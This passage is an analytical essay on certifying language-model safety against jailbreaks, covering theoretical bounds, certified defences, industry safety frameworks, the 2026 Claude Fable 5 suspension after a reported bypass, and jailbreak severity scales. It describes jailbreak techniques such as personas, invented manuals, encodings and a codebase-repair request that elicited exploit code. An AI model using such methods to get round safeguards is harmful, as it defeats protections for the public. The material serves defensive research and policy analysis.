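The length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so making the bad behaviour rarer helps very little. With $\alpha=10^{-9}$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=20$, two sentences are enough. Making the ill-behaved component another billion times rarer adds about one sentence.

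Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\beta$ is between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models. To test the theory, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, had the copy write prompts, and gave these to the original model. They estimated that the original would become disagreeable after about three sentences, which was close to what they observed. These results are not direct evidence about long technical instructions for a weapon, because the experiments covered disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the theory describes only the next sentence.

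The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour with a positive probability, but the theorem also requires that text in the prompt can count as evidence for the ill-behaved component. If a model gave a harmful answer one time in a million whatever the prompt, no prompt could make that answer more likely, so the theorem could not apply.

The theorem also treats the prompt and the answer as one continuous text. But a chat model can distinguish the user's words from its own, and a developer can train it to refuse hostile prompts, so a hostile prompt need not lead to a hostile answer. Hostile prompts did lead to hostile answers in the Llama experiment, but that model dates from 2023.

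### The statistical argument

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) split each prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. For a fixed concept, the model has $n$ possible answers, $h$ of them harmful. Its probabilities for these answers form a point in an $(n-1)$-dimensional space. The point lies in the harmful zone if the probabilities of the harmful answers total at least $p$.

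The theorem assumes that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible, and that changing the query can move the point a distance $r$ towards the harmful zone. Consider all the models that training might produce. The chance that the attacker can jailbreak a randomly chosen one is then at least

$$1-K\Big(1-\Phi\big(a+r\sqrt{n-1}\big)\Big),\qquad a\approx\frac{h-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p(1-p)}}$$

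where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor $K$ measures how densely the trained models cluster in the part of the safe zone that the attacker cannot reach, compared with models scattered evenly over the whole space.

Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, 101 of them are harmful, and $p$ is 1%. Then $a$ is about 29. Even if the attacker cannot move the point at all, the term that $K$ multiplies is below $10^{-179}$, so a jailbreak looks certain unless $K$ is enormous.

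But $K$ can easily be enormous in 1,000 dimensions. If training confines the models to a region one tenth as wide in each direction, their density rises by a factor of $10^{1{,}000}$. If that region is also out of the attacker's reach, the bound falls below zero and gives no information. The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", therefore overstates the result, which is that jailbreaks are unavoidable unless training concentrates models deep inside the safe zone. Safety training tries to do exactly that.

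The distance $r$ is also an assumption about the attacker, not a result of the theorem. A developer still has to attack a real model to find out how far a change of wording can move it.

### Short prompts, filters and missing knowledge

One reply to Wolf and colleagues is to limit the length of prompts, which they themselves suggest could serve as a guardrail in theory. However, their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and shorter prompts may also work. A length limit guarantees safety only if there is a cap on how much any single sentence can help the attacker. If no sentence can multiply the odds by more than $e^M$, then after $L$ sentences the odds are at most

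$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{ML}$$

With $M=20$ and a limit of ten sentences, $\alpha$ would have to be about $10^{-92}$ to keep the odds below 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows $M$ for a real model, because it is a maximum over all sentences, while $\beta$ is a lower bound on an average. A ten-sentence limit would also rule out many common uses of these models, such as summarising reports.

Output filters are a stronger reply, since both theorems describe a model without one. A filter that stopped every harmful answer would leave no harmful behaviour for a prompt to amplify, but if it misses some, an attacker can look for prompts that produce those. Wolf and colleagues analyse a filter that samples several answers and returns the best-behaved one. At $\beta=20$, choosing among 1,000 answers lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only about a third of a sentence.

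A developer could also remove the dangerous knowledge. Su and colleagues' assumption that harmful answers remain possible would then fail, and in the other theorem the component that the prompt amplifies would be gone. Ordinary safety training does not remove this knowledge. Su and colleagues point out that it penalises the model for moving far from an earlier version that could produce harmful answers. They changed the penalty so that, for harmful requests, training compares the model with the earlier version's response to a safer form of the request. Average attack success on HarmBench fell from 42% to 37%, so most of the successful attacks still worked.

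Even completely removing dangerous knowledge from a model would protect only against harms that require special knowledge, which writing a threatening letter does not. An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt or letting the model search the web. Legitimate researchers would lose access to the knowledge too.

### Certificates for edited prompts

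A certificate is a proof that some bound holds for every member of a stated set. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives one for harmful prompts to which an attacker adds a limited number of word fragments. Its procedure, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. If the fragments are added at the end, the procedure removes the last fragment, then the last two, and so on up to $d$, and runs the filter on every shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

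If the attacker added at most $d$ fragments, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. The procedure therefore catches the altered prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original. For harmful prompts $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal H$ and additions $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal H}[\text{caught}(x+u)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal H}[\text{filter catches }x]\quad\text{for all }|u|\le d$$

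With $d=20$ and a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, 21 checks cover about $10^{100}$ possible endings. Without the procedure, 12 fragments added by GCG were enough to reduce one filter's detection rate to zero.

The certificate guarantees only the detection rate that the filter achieves on unaltered harmful prompts. Llama 2 caught 92% of these prompts when used as the filter, and DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, caught all 120 in its test set. DistilBERT's true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three for tests with no failures.

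Covering more kinds of edits takes more computation. If the attacker can scatter the additions through the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination of erased fragments. With DistilBERT, checking a harmless prompt took 0.3 seconds when the procedure erased up to two fragments and 28 seconds when it erased up to six. More checks also make the filter more likely to wrongly flag a harmless prompt. A faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught over 90% of GCG attacks, but it has no certified guarantee.

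Smoothing defences make many randomly altered copies of a prompt and take a vote over the results. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides random parts of the prompt. Suppose each vote is based on 10 of a prompt's 100 fragments, and an attacker has replaced five of the 100. Then 58% of the possible selections contain no replaced fragments, so the attack can change at most 42% of the votes. If at least 93% of the votes on the original prompt were "harmful", a majority will still be "harmful" after the attack. The defence abstains when its sample of votes is not decisive enough to certify the result.

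Such certificates take a lot of computation because they require many samples. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random versions of each prompt and certified 50 prompts for each configuration of the defence. Running all the configurations took about two weeks on eight specialised processors. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence, so if errors are independent, there is about a 61% chance that all 50 certificates for a given configuration are correct.

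### Sound bounds for one prompt

Nazeri and colleagues leave the prompt fixed and consider all the answers it might produce. These form a tree in which each branch adds one word fragment with a known probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that text. If the search has found a set $\mathcal Y$ of separate harmful branches, then

$$\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y}\pi(y|x)\;\le\;p(x)$$

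Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the search can stop there and add the whole branch. The search follows likely branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity on known harmful answers. The bound holds even if this guess about where to look is wrong, because the search adds only branches that the harm detector has flagged.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive for a bomb. With a budget of 1,000 generated fragments, the search proved at one setting that the chance of a harmful answer was at least $6\times10^{-7}$. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave an upper limit of 4.9% at 95% confidence. The true chance could lie anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

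A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer can show that a model exceeds a per-prompt limit, but it cannot show that the model stays within the limit. To get a comparable upper bound, the search would have to find harmless branches that together hold nearly all the probability, which is much harder when answers are long and varied.

### Certificates over stated distributions

Sampling can cover many prompts if the tester first defines a distribution over them. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) added random prefixes to a set of prompts and computed confidence bounds on the chance of a biased response. The prefixes were random word fragments, mixtures of human-written jailbreaks, or small changes to a jailbreak's internal representation. An earlier version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), justifies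 sampling on the grounds that calculating the probability exactly may be impossible even in principle, and that deterministic bounds need access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not release.

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) used a method called C3LLM to extend the approach to conversations. The method links questions with similar meanings in a graph and samples conversations as paths through it. In the adaptive version, the simulated attacker tends to move towards the harmful target after an answer and away from it after a refusal. The certificate bounds the chance that at least one answer in the conversation reveals the target. For the worst model, the lower bound was as high as 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest risk, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest.

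The adaptive attacker follows a fixed rule, so it still produces a fixed distribution of conversations for each model, but a real attacker can invent a question that is not in the graph. An upper bound on the average also permits individual conversations that always fail, if they are rare in the distribution. The paper does not try to rule these out, on the expectation that every language model has some conversation that leads to a catastrophic answer.

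*BEAVER* combines this kind of sampling with its bounds for single prompts. Its prompts pair a request with one of 100 to 200 adversarial instructions, such as a jailbreak persona. In the privacy test, at least 42% of the contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for defining such distributions of prompts, so others can check what a certificate covers.

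### A bound that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, did prove a bound for every prompt, for chatbots that should stick to one subject. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model $G$, trained only on that subject, which never sees the user's prompt. The main model $\pi$ proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ fragments, and the system accepts it only if

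$$\pi(y|x)\le 2^{kN}\,G(y)$$

After $T$ rejected proposals, the system abstains. In each round, the chance of proposing and accepting $y$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, so over all $T$ rounds the chance of returning $y$ is at most

$$2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

No jailbreak can break this bound, because the attacker cannot influence $G$. Suppose a forbidden answer has 50 fragments and the guide gives each a probability of 1%. With $k=3$ and $T=1$, the chance of returning that exact answer is at most about $10^{-55}$.

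An attacker, however, would accept any wording of the forbidden information. For all forbidden answers of 50 fragments together, the bound is $2^{150}$, or about $10^{45}$, times the guide's total probability of writing one of them. The bound is useful only if that total is far below $10^{-45}$, which no sample of answers could confirm. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute a bound for the whole forbidden set, so they report the worst bound for any single answer in a test collection.

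The guide also measures whether an answer fits the subject, not whether it is safe. A medical chatbot could explain a lethal dose in ordinary medical language, and the guide would rate the answer as typical. In their first tests, the researchers set $k$ so that the system would wrongly reject 10% of texts on the right subject. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that guides trained from scratch generalise poorly, and proposes using pretrained ones.

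### Small changes and simplified models

Worst-case bounds over a whole neighbourhood of inputs exist, but they need strong assumptions. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the assumption that a model's error $R$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of divergence $D$ between its answer distributions. This gives, for every small edit $x'$ of a prompt $x$,

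$$R(x')\le R(x)+L\,\sup_{z\text{ near }x}D\big(\pi(\cdot|x),\pi(\cdot|z)\big)$$

The paper replaces the largest divergence with an average over random edits, which can be measured. This step is invalid because the average can be far smaller than the maximum when a single rewording has a large effect, as some rewordings did in the tests by Angell and colleagues. The paper also subtracts a term for the model's uncertainty. This makes the inequality false, even without any edit, if a perfectly calibrated model is unsure of the answer.

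Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, bound the worst case over a Wasserstein ball for a transformer with a single layer and simplified, linear attention. The model predicts numbers from $N$ examples in its prompt. If $d$ is the dimension of the task, $m$ the size of the attention heads and $\rho$ the radius, the worst average error is at most

$$\text{ordinary error}+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

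A model with four times the capacity $m$ can therefore tolerate about twice the shift. Experiments on artificial tasks showed similar scaling. But the errors are inaccurate numerical predictions in a regression problem, so the title's claim about safety does not carry over to jailbreaks. A larger language model may predict more accurately but also know more about making weapons.

The certificates differ most in the attacks they leave out.

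| Certificate | Prompts covered | What it bounds | Models tested | An attack it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Harmful prompts with up to $d$ added fragments | The filter's detection rate | Llama 2 and DistilBERT, as filters | The same request in the past tense |
| *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* | Prompts with a limited number of changed or added fragments | Detection of each harmful prompt | Diffusion language models and GPT-4o, used to clean up prompts | A translation into Zulu |
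| Nazeri and colleagues | One prompt | Chance of a harmful answer, from below | Llama 3B and 8B, Phi-4 | The same prompt with one word changed |
| C3LLM | Conversations drawn from a question graph | Chance of at least one catastrophic answer | Large commercial and open models | A question missing from the graph |
| Emde and colleagues | Every prompt | Chance of one exact answer | Gemma 2B and Llama 8B | A request for harmful advice within the permitted subject |
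| *Bigger Is Safer* | Regression tasks near a reference distribution | Average prediction error | One-layer transformer; 21 models of 0.1B to 7B parameters for rough comparison | Any jailbreak |

### Who decides what counts as harmful

A certificate about harmful answers also needs a way to recognise harm. Nazeri and colleagues used a list of chemical names in their explosives tests, so a refusal that mentions one of the chemicals counts as harmful and a complete recipe that uses code names counts as safe. According to a plain-language account of the work, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, C3LLM relies on a ChatGPT-based judge. In erase-and-check, the judge is the filter applied to the prompts.

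The proof applies to the judge's verdicts. For true harm, the best available statement is

$$\Pr(\text{harmful})\le\Pr(\text{flagged})+\Pr(\text{harmful but not flagged})$$

The certificate bounds the first term on the right but not the second. Suppose it shows that the judge flags at most 1 answer in 100,000, and suppose the judge misses 23.6% of harmful answers, as FAR.AI's graders did. If the misses do not depend on the prompt, the true rate of harmful answers is at most about 1.3 in 100,000. But if an attacker asks for the answer in a cipher, the judge may miss every harmful answer, and then the certificate gives no protection.

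A guarantee for every prompt would therefore need a judge that is right about every answer the model might give. A developer with such a judge could use it to filter the model's outputs and would not need to prove anything about the model.

Developers can test the judge as well. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) selects the instructions for a judge model and certifies the judge's error rates on separate samples of malicious and harmless prompts. The method accounts for the number of instructions tried and selects none if none passes. Certifying a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 labelled malicious prompts with no misses. The certificate also holds only if later malicious prompts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which they will not if an attacker looks for the judge's mistakes.

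## How do developers and governments write the constraint in practice?

Developers' policies on dangerous capabilities describe an attacker by skill, resources and access, and name a harm that this attacker must not be able to cause with the model's help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes tests of dangerous capabilities as a way to find out what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. The policies seldom mention a prompt distribution, and they don't promise that no prompt will lead to that harm. They amount to a robust constraint over all the prompts the attacker could find, but they usually give no figure for the attacker's budget or the permitted failure rate.

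### Attackers instead of distributions

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set stricter requirements for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had to show by red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get such help consistently. It also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly. A single harmful answer would not violate either condition. Anthropic has since moved to a third version of the policy.

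OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a lower threshold for models that give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and a higher one for models that help experts create new threats. OpenAI can argue that its safeguards are sufficient because the model refuses, because monitoring stops malicious users before they do too much harm, or because only trusted people have access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe. It also reviews each model before staff use it and again before release.

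Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) considers attackers with low to medium resources. Companies can choose to sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, but set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

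xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a different approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as one of two companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. Under its 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries.

| Document (2025 versions) | Attacker or test | Limit on failures |
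|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | People with a basic technical background who try persistently | No number |
| OpenAI's framework | Novices, then experts | No number |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Attackers with low to medium resources | No number |
| EU Code of Practice | Adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks | Each company sets its own criteria |
| xAI's framework | A set of restricted queries | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered |

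xAI's limit is easy to check, but it is an average over one set of queries. A model could meet it and still give in to any jailbreak missing from that set.

Average rates, like the ones OpenAI's Deployment Simulation forecasts, are better suited to common, individually small harms such as harassment or invented facts. Some tests also state adversarial results as rates. The security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For help with chemical weapons, the figures in November 2026 were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon.

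Without numbers, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has kept an attacker-based promise. "Highly unlikely" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and "realistic resources" could mean $100 or $1 million. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies and found that they tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. The paper acknowledges that this approach may be sensible while the technology is uncertain, but the approach leaves outsiders with little to assess before a risk materialises.

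Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, government agencies rather than companies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months and set the safeguards for each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards.

### A floor built from known attacks

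FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with the leaderboard in July 2026, starts from a list of common jailbreak techniques. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered version of these techniques should reliably get a model to give practical help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or cyberattacks. This approach avoids the question of how strong an attacker a developer should plan for.

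The list contains the 67 building blocks used for the leaderboard. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, such as an invented technical manual with gaps for the model to fill in. Another 21 strengthen an attack, for instance by appealing to a false authority or adding made-up examples of the model complying. Seventeen change the form of the request, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image, and six are follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because providers block widely circulated ones.

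If a model fails the standard, its developer could have prevented the weakness with better engineering, since several developers already use publicly described defences against such attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence about a model's robustness, because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in it.

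The word "reliably" also permits some jailbreaks that are useful to attackers. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests in a domain falls short of the leaderboard's 75% threshold, but an attacker could still use it to get most of the answers. Timm and colleagues plan to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, so a developer that keeps the same safeguards could fail a later version.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

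In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a single bypass. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

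On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

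Anthropic argued that the outputs gave attackers nothing new. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, among them Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

The government published much less of its reasoning. Anthropic says the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government was worried about the models' cyber abilities, and that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities.

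Harmless outputs would not prove that the safeguards worked. Anthropic called the outputs routine defensive work, but that describes the list of vulnerabilities better than the demonstration code. After the episode, Anthropic published categories that class exploit development as high-risk, and it intends to block such work in Fable 5. Its comparison with other models covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. To show that the bypass was harmless in general, Anthropic would have to test what else the same method could make Fable 5 do. It said that the technique exposed none of the cyber capabilities unique to Mythos, but it published no details of such a test.

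On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and by 30 June it had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The Center for AI Safety describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The government had also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which began on 26 June with a small group of partners.

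### When every bypass counts as a breach

Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would essentially halt new releases of leading models. This is plausible if any successful bypass is enough for a recall. If one user in a million ever gets past a model's safeguards, about 100 people will do so among 100 million users. Whether a model met a zero-failure standard would then depend more on how many people had tried to break it than on how dangerous it was.

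Such a standard can also discourage caution. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless to avoid missing dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests within the margin does little harm. But if every bypass counts as a breach, a wider margin gives testers more refusals to overturn. The developer could reduce its breach count by blocking less, even though more dangerous requests would then get through.

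The case for a temporary suspension is stronger. On the day of the directive, the government may not have known whether the method worked only on simple flaws or could bypass all the model's safeguards. Eighteen days without Fable 5 hurt Anthropic and its users, but the loss was limited, whereas a universal jailbreak could have caused lasting damage. Even so, a government needs a rule for deciding when the danger has passed, and no agreed rule existed.

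Outside observers also disagreed about what counts as a failure. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reported that people got around the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days of its release. SecurityWeek covered another bypass claimed by an individual researcher. Anthropic replied that some of the researcher's examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that its main safeguards are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not switch them off.

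### Grading jailbreaks by severity

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step up is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
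- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks for which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the initial level. Assessors can raise it, for instance when a jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

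In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own jailbreak rating. Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like the first three scores in Anthropic's draft. The Forum modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

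A developer with a severity scale can set a separate limit for each level. It might tolerate many level-1 jailbreaks, promise to fix level-3 jailbreaks within a day, and withdraw a model if it cannot contain a level-4 jailbreak. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

The capability score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have scored high. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's bypass would probably also score zero if Anthropic's tests are right.

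Comparing a model with existing tools makes sense when deciding about that model alone, since withdrawing it does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Across an industry, however, the comparison can hide a large increase in danger. Suppose each new model gives attackers one unit more help than the best model before it, and only a gain of two units counts as serious. After ten releases, attackers have ten more units of help, though no single release counted as serious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure risk relative to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A developer could reduce the problem by also reporting each model's gain over a fixed baseline, such as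 the tools available in January 2025.

It also matters who assigns the scores, because a developer has an obvious interest in low ones. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes how FAR.AI reports jailbreaks to AI companies, which listen but dispute the severity, decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale makes such disputes easier to settle only if someone other than the developer can see the evidence and check the score.

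### From "no prompt works" to "no attacker succeeds for long"

Anthropic says plainly that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. For Fable 5, it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect and stop successful attacks quickly. One way to write such an aim is

$$\Pr(\text{attacker gets }K\text{ harmful answers before losing access})\le\delta$$

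for every attacker in a stated class. $K$ is the number of answers the attacker needs to do serious harm.

Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak that always works, and after each harmful answer the provider has a 10% chance of noticing and closing the account. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.6% chance of getting 50 answers from one account. With 100 accounts, the chance that at least one lasts that long rises to 44%. The attacker would do even better by continuing the same project from one account to the next.

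Account checks are therefore part of the constraint. They make it harder to replace a closed account and let a provider give verified users more help than unverified ones. Anthropic intends to block penetration testing and similar work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate. A provider may know little about its customers. In June, for example, Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

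Patching limits the time for which a jailbreak remains useful. If attackers find $\lambda$ new jailbreaks a month and each works for an average of $T$ months before the provider blocks it, then on average $\lambda T$ of them work at any moment. If the discoveries are independent and equally likely at any time, the share of time during which at least one works is

$$1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

If attackers discover one jailbreak a month, a provider that takes two days to block each one is exposed about 6% of the time, and one that takes 15 days is exposed about 39% of the time. Those days have to be counted from when an attacker first uses the jailbreak. A provider's promise to act once it confirms a jailbreak doesn't cover the time before anyone notices it, which may be most of the exposure.

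To support such a claim, a developer needs to test the whole system. Testers could attack the live service from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team, using harmless substitutes for the most dangerous requests. They would record how many answers they got, how long each account lasted and how soon they could get a new one. If about 300 such attacks all fall short of $K$ answers, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1 in 100 would reach it. The attacks should include both new and familiar techniques.

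Patches also need testing. The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so testers would also have to try variations on it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about vulnerabilities in their models, including jailbreaks, under its *FMF Information-Sharing* agreement of March 2025. Anthropic also invites outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5.

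A developer also has to look for attacks that its monitors missed. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, even though this hurts its relations with them. When it learns of a new technique, it can search the past 30 days of conversations for earlier uses, but it can't check further back unless it has kept some records for longer.

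Closing an attacker's account quickly helps less when $K$ is 1, because the attacker has everything they need after one answer. For such harms, the developer has to show that the attacker is unlikely to get even that one answer. Monitoring helps only if it catches the attacker during the search for a jailbreak or blocks the answer before it arrives.
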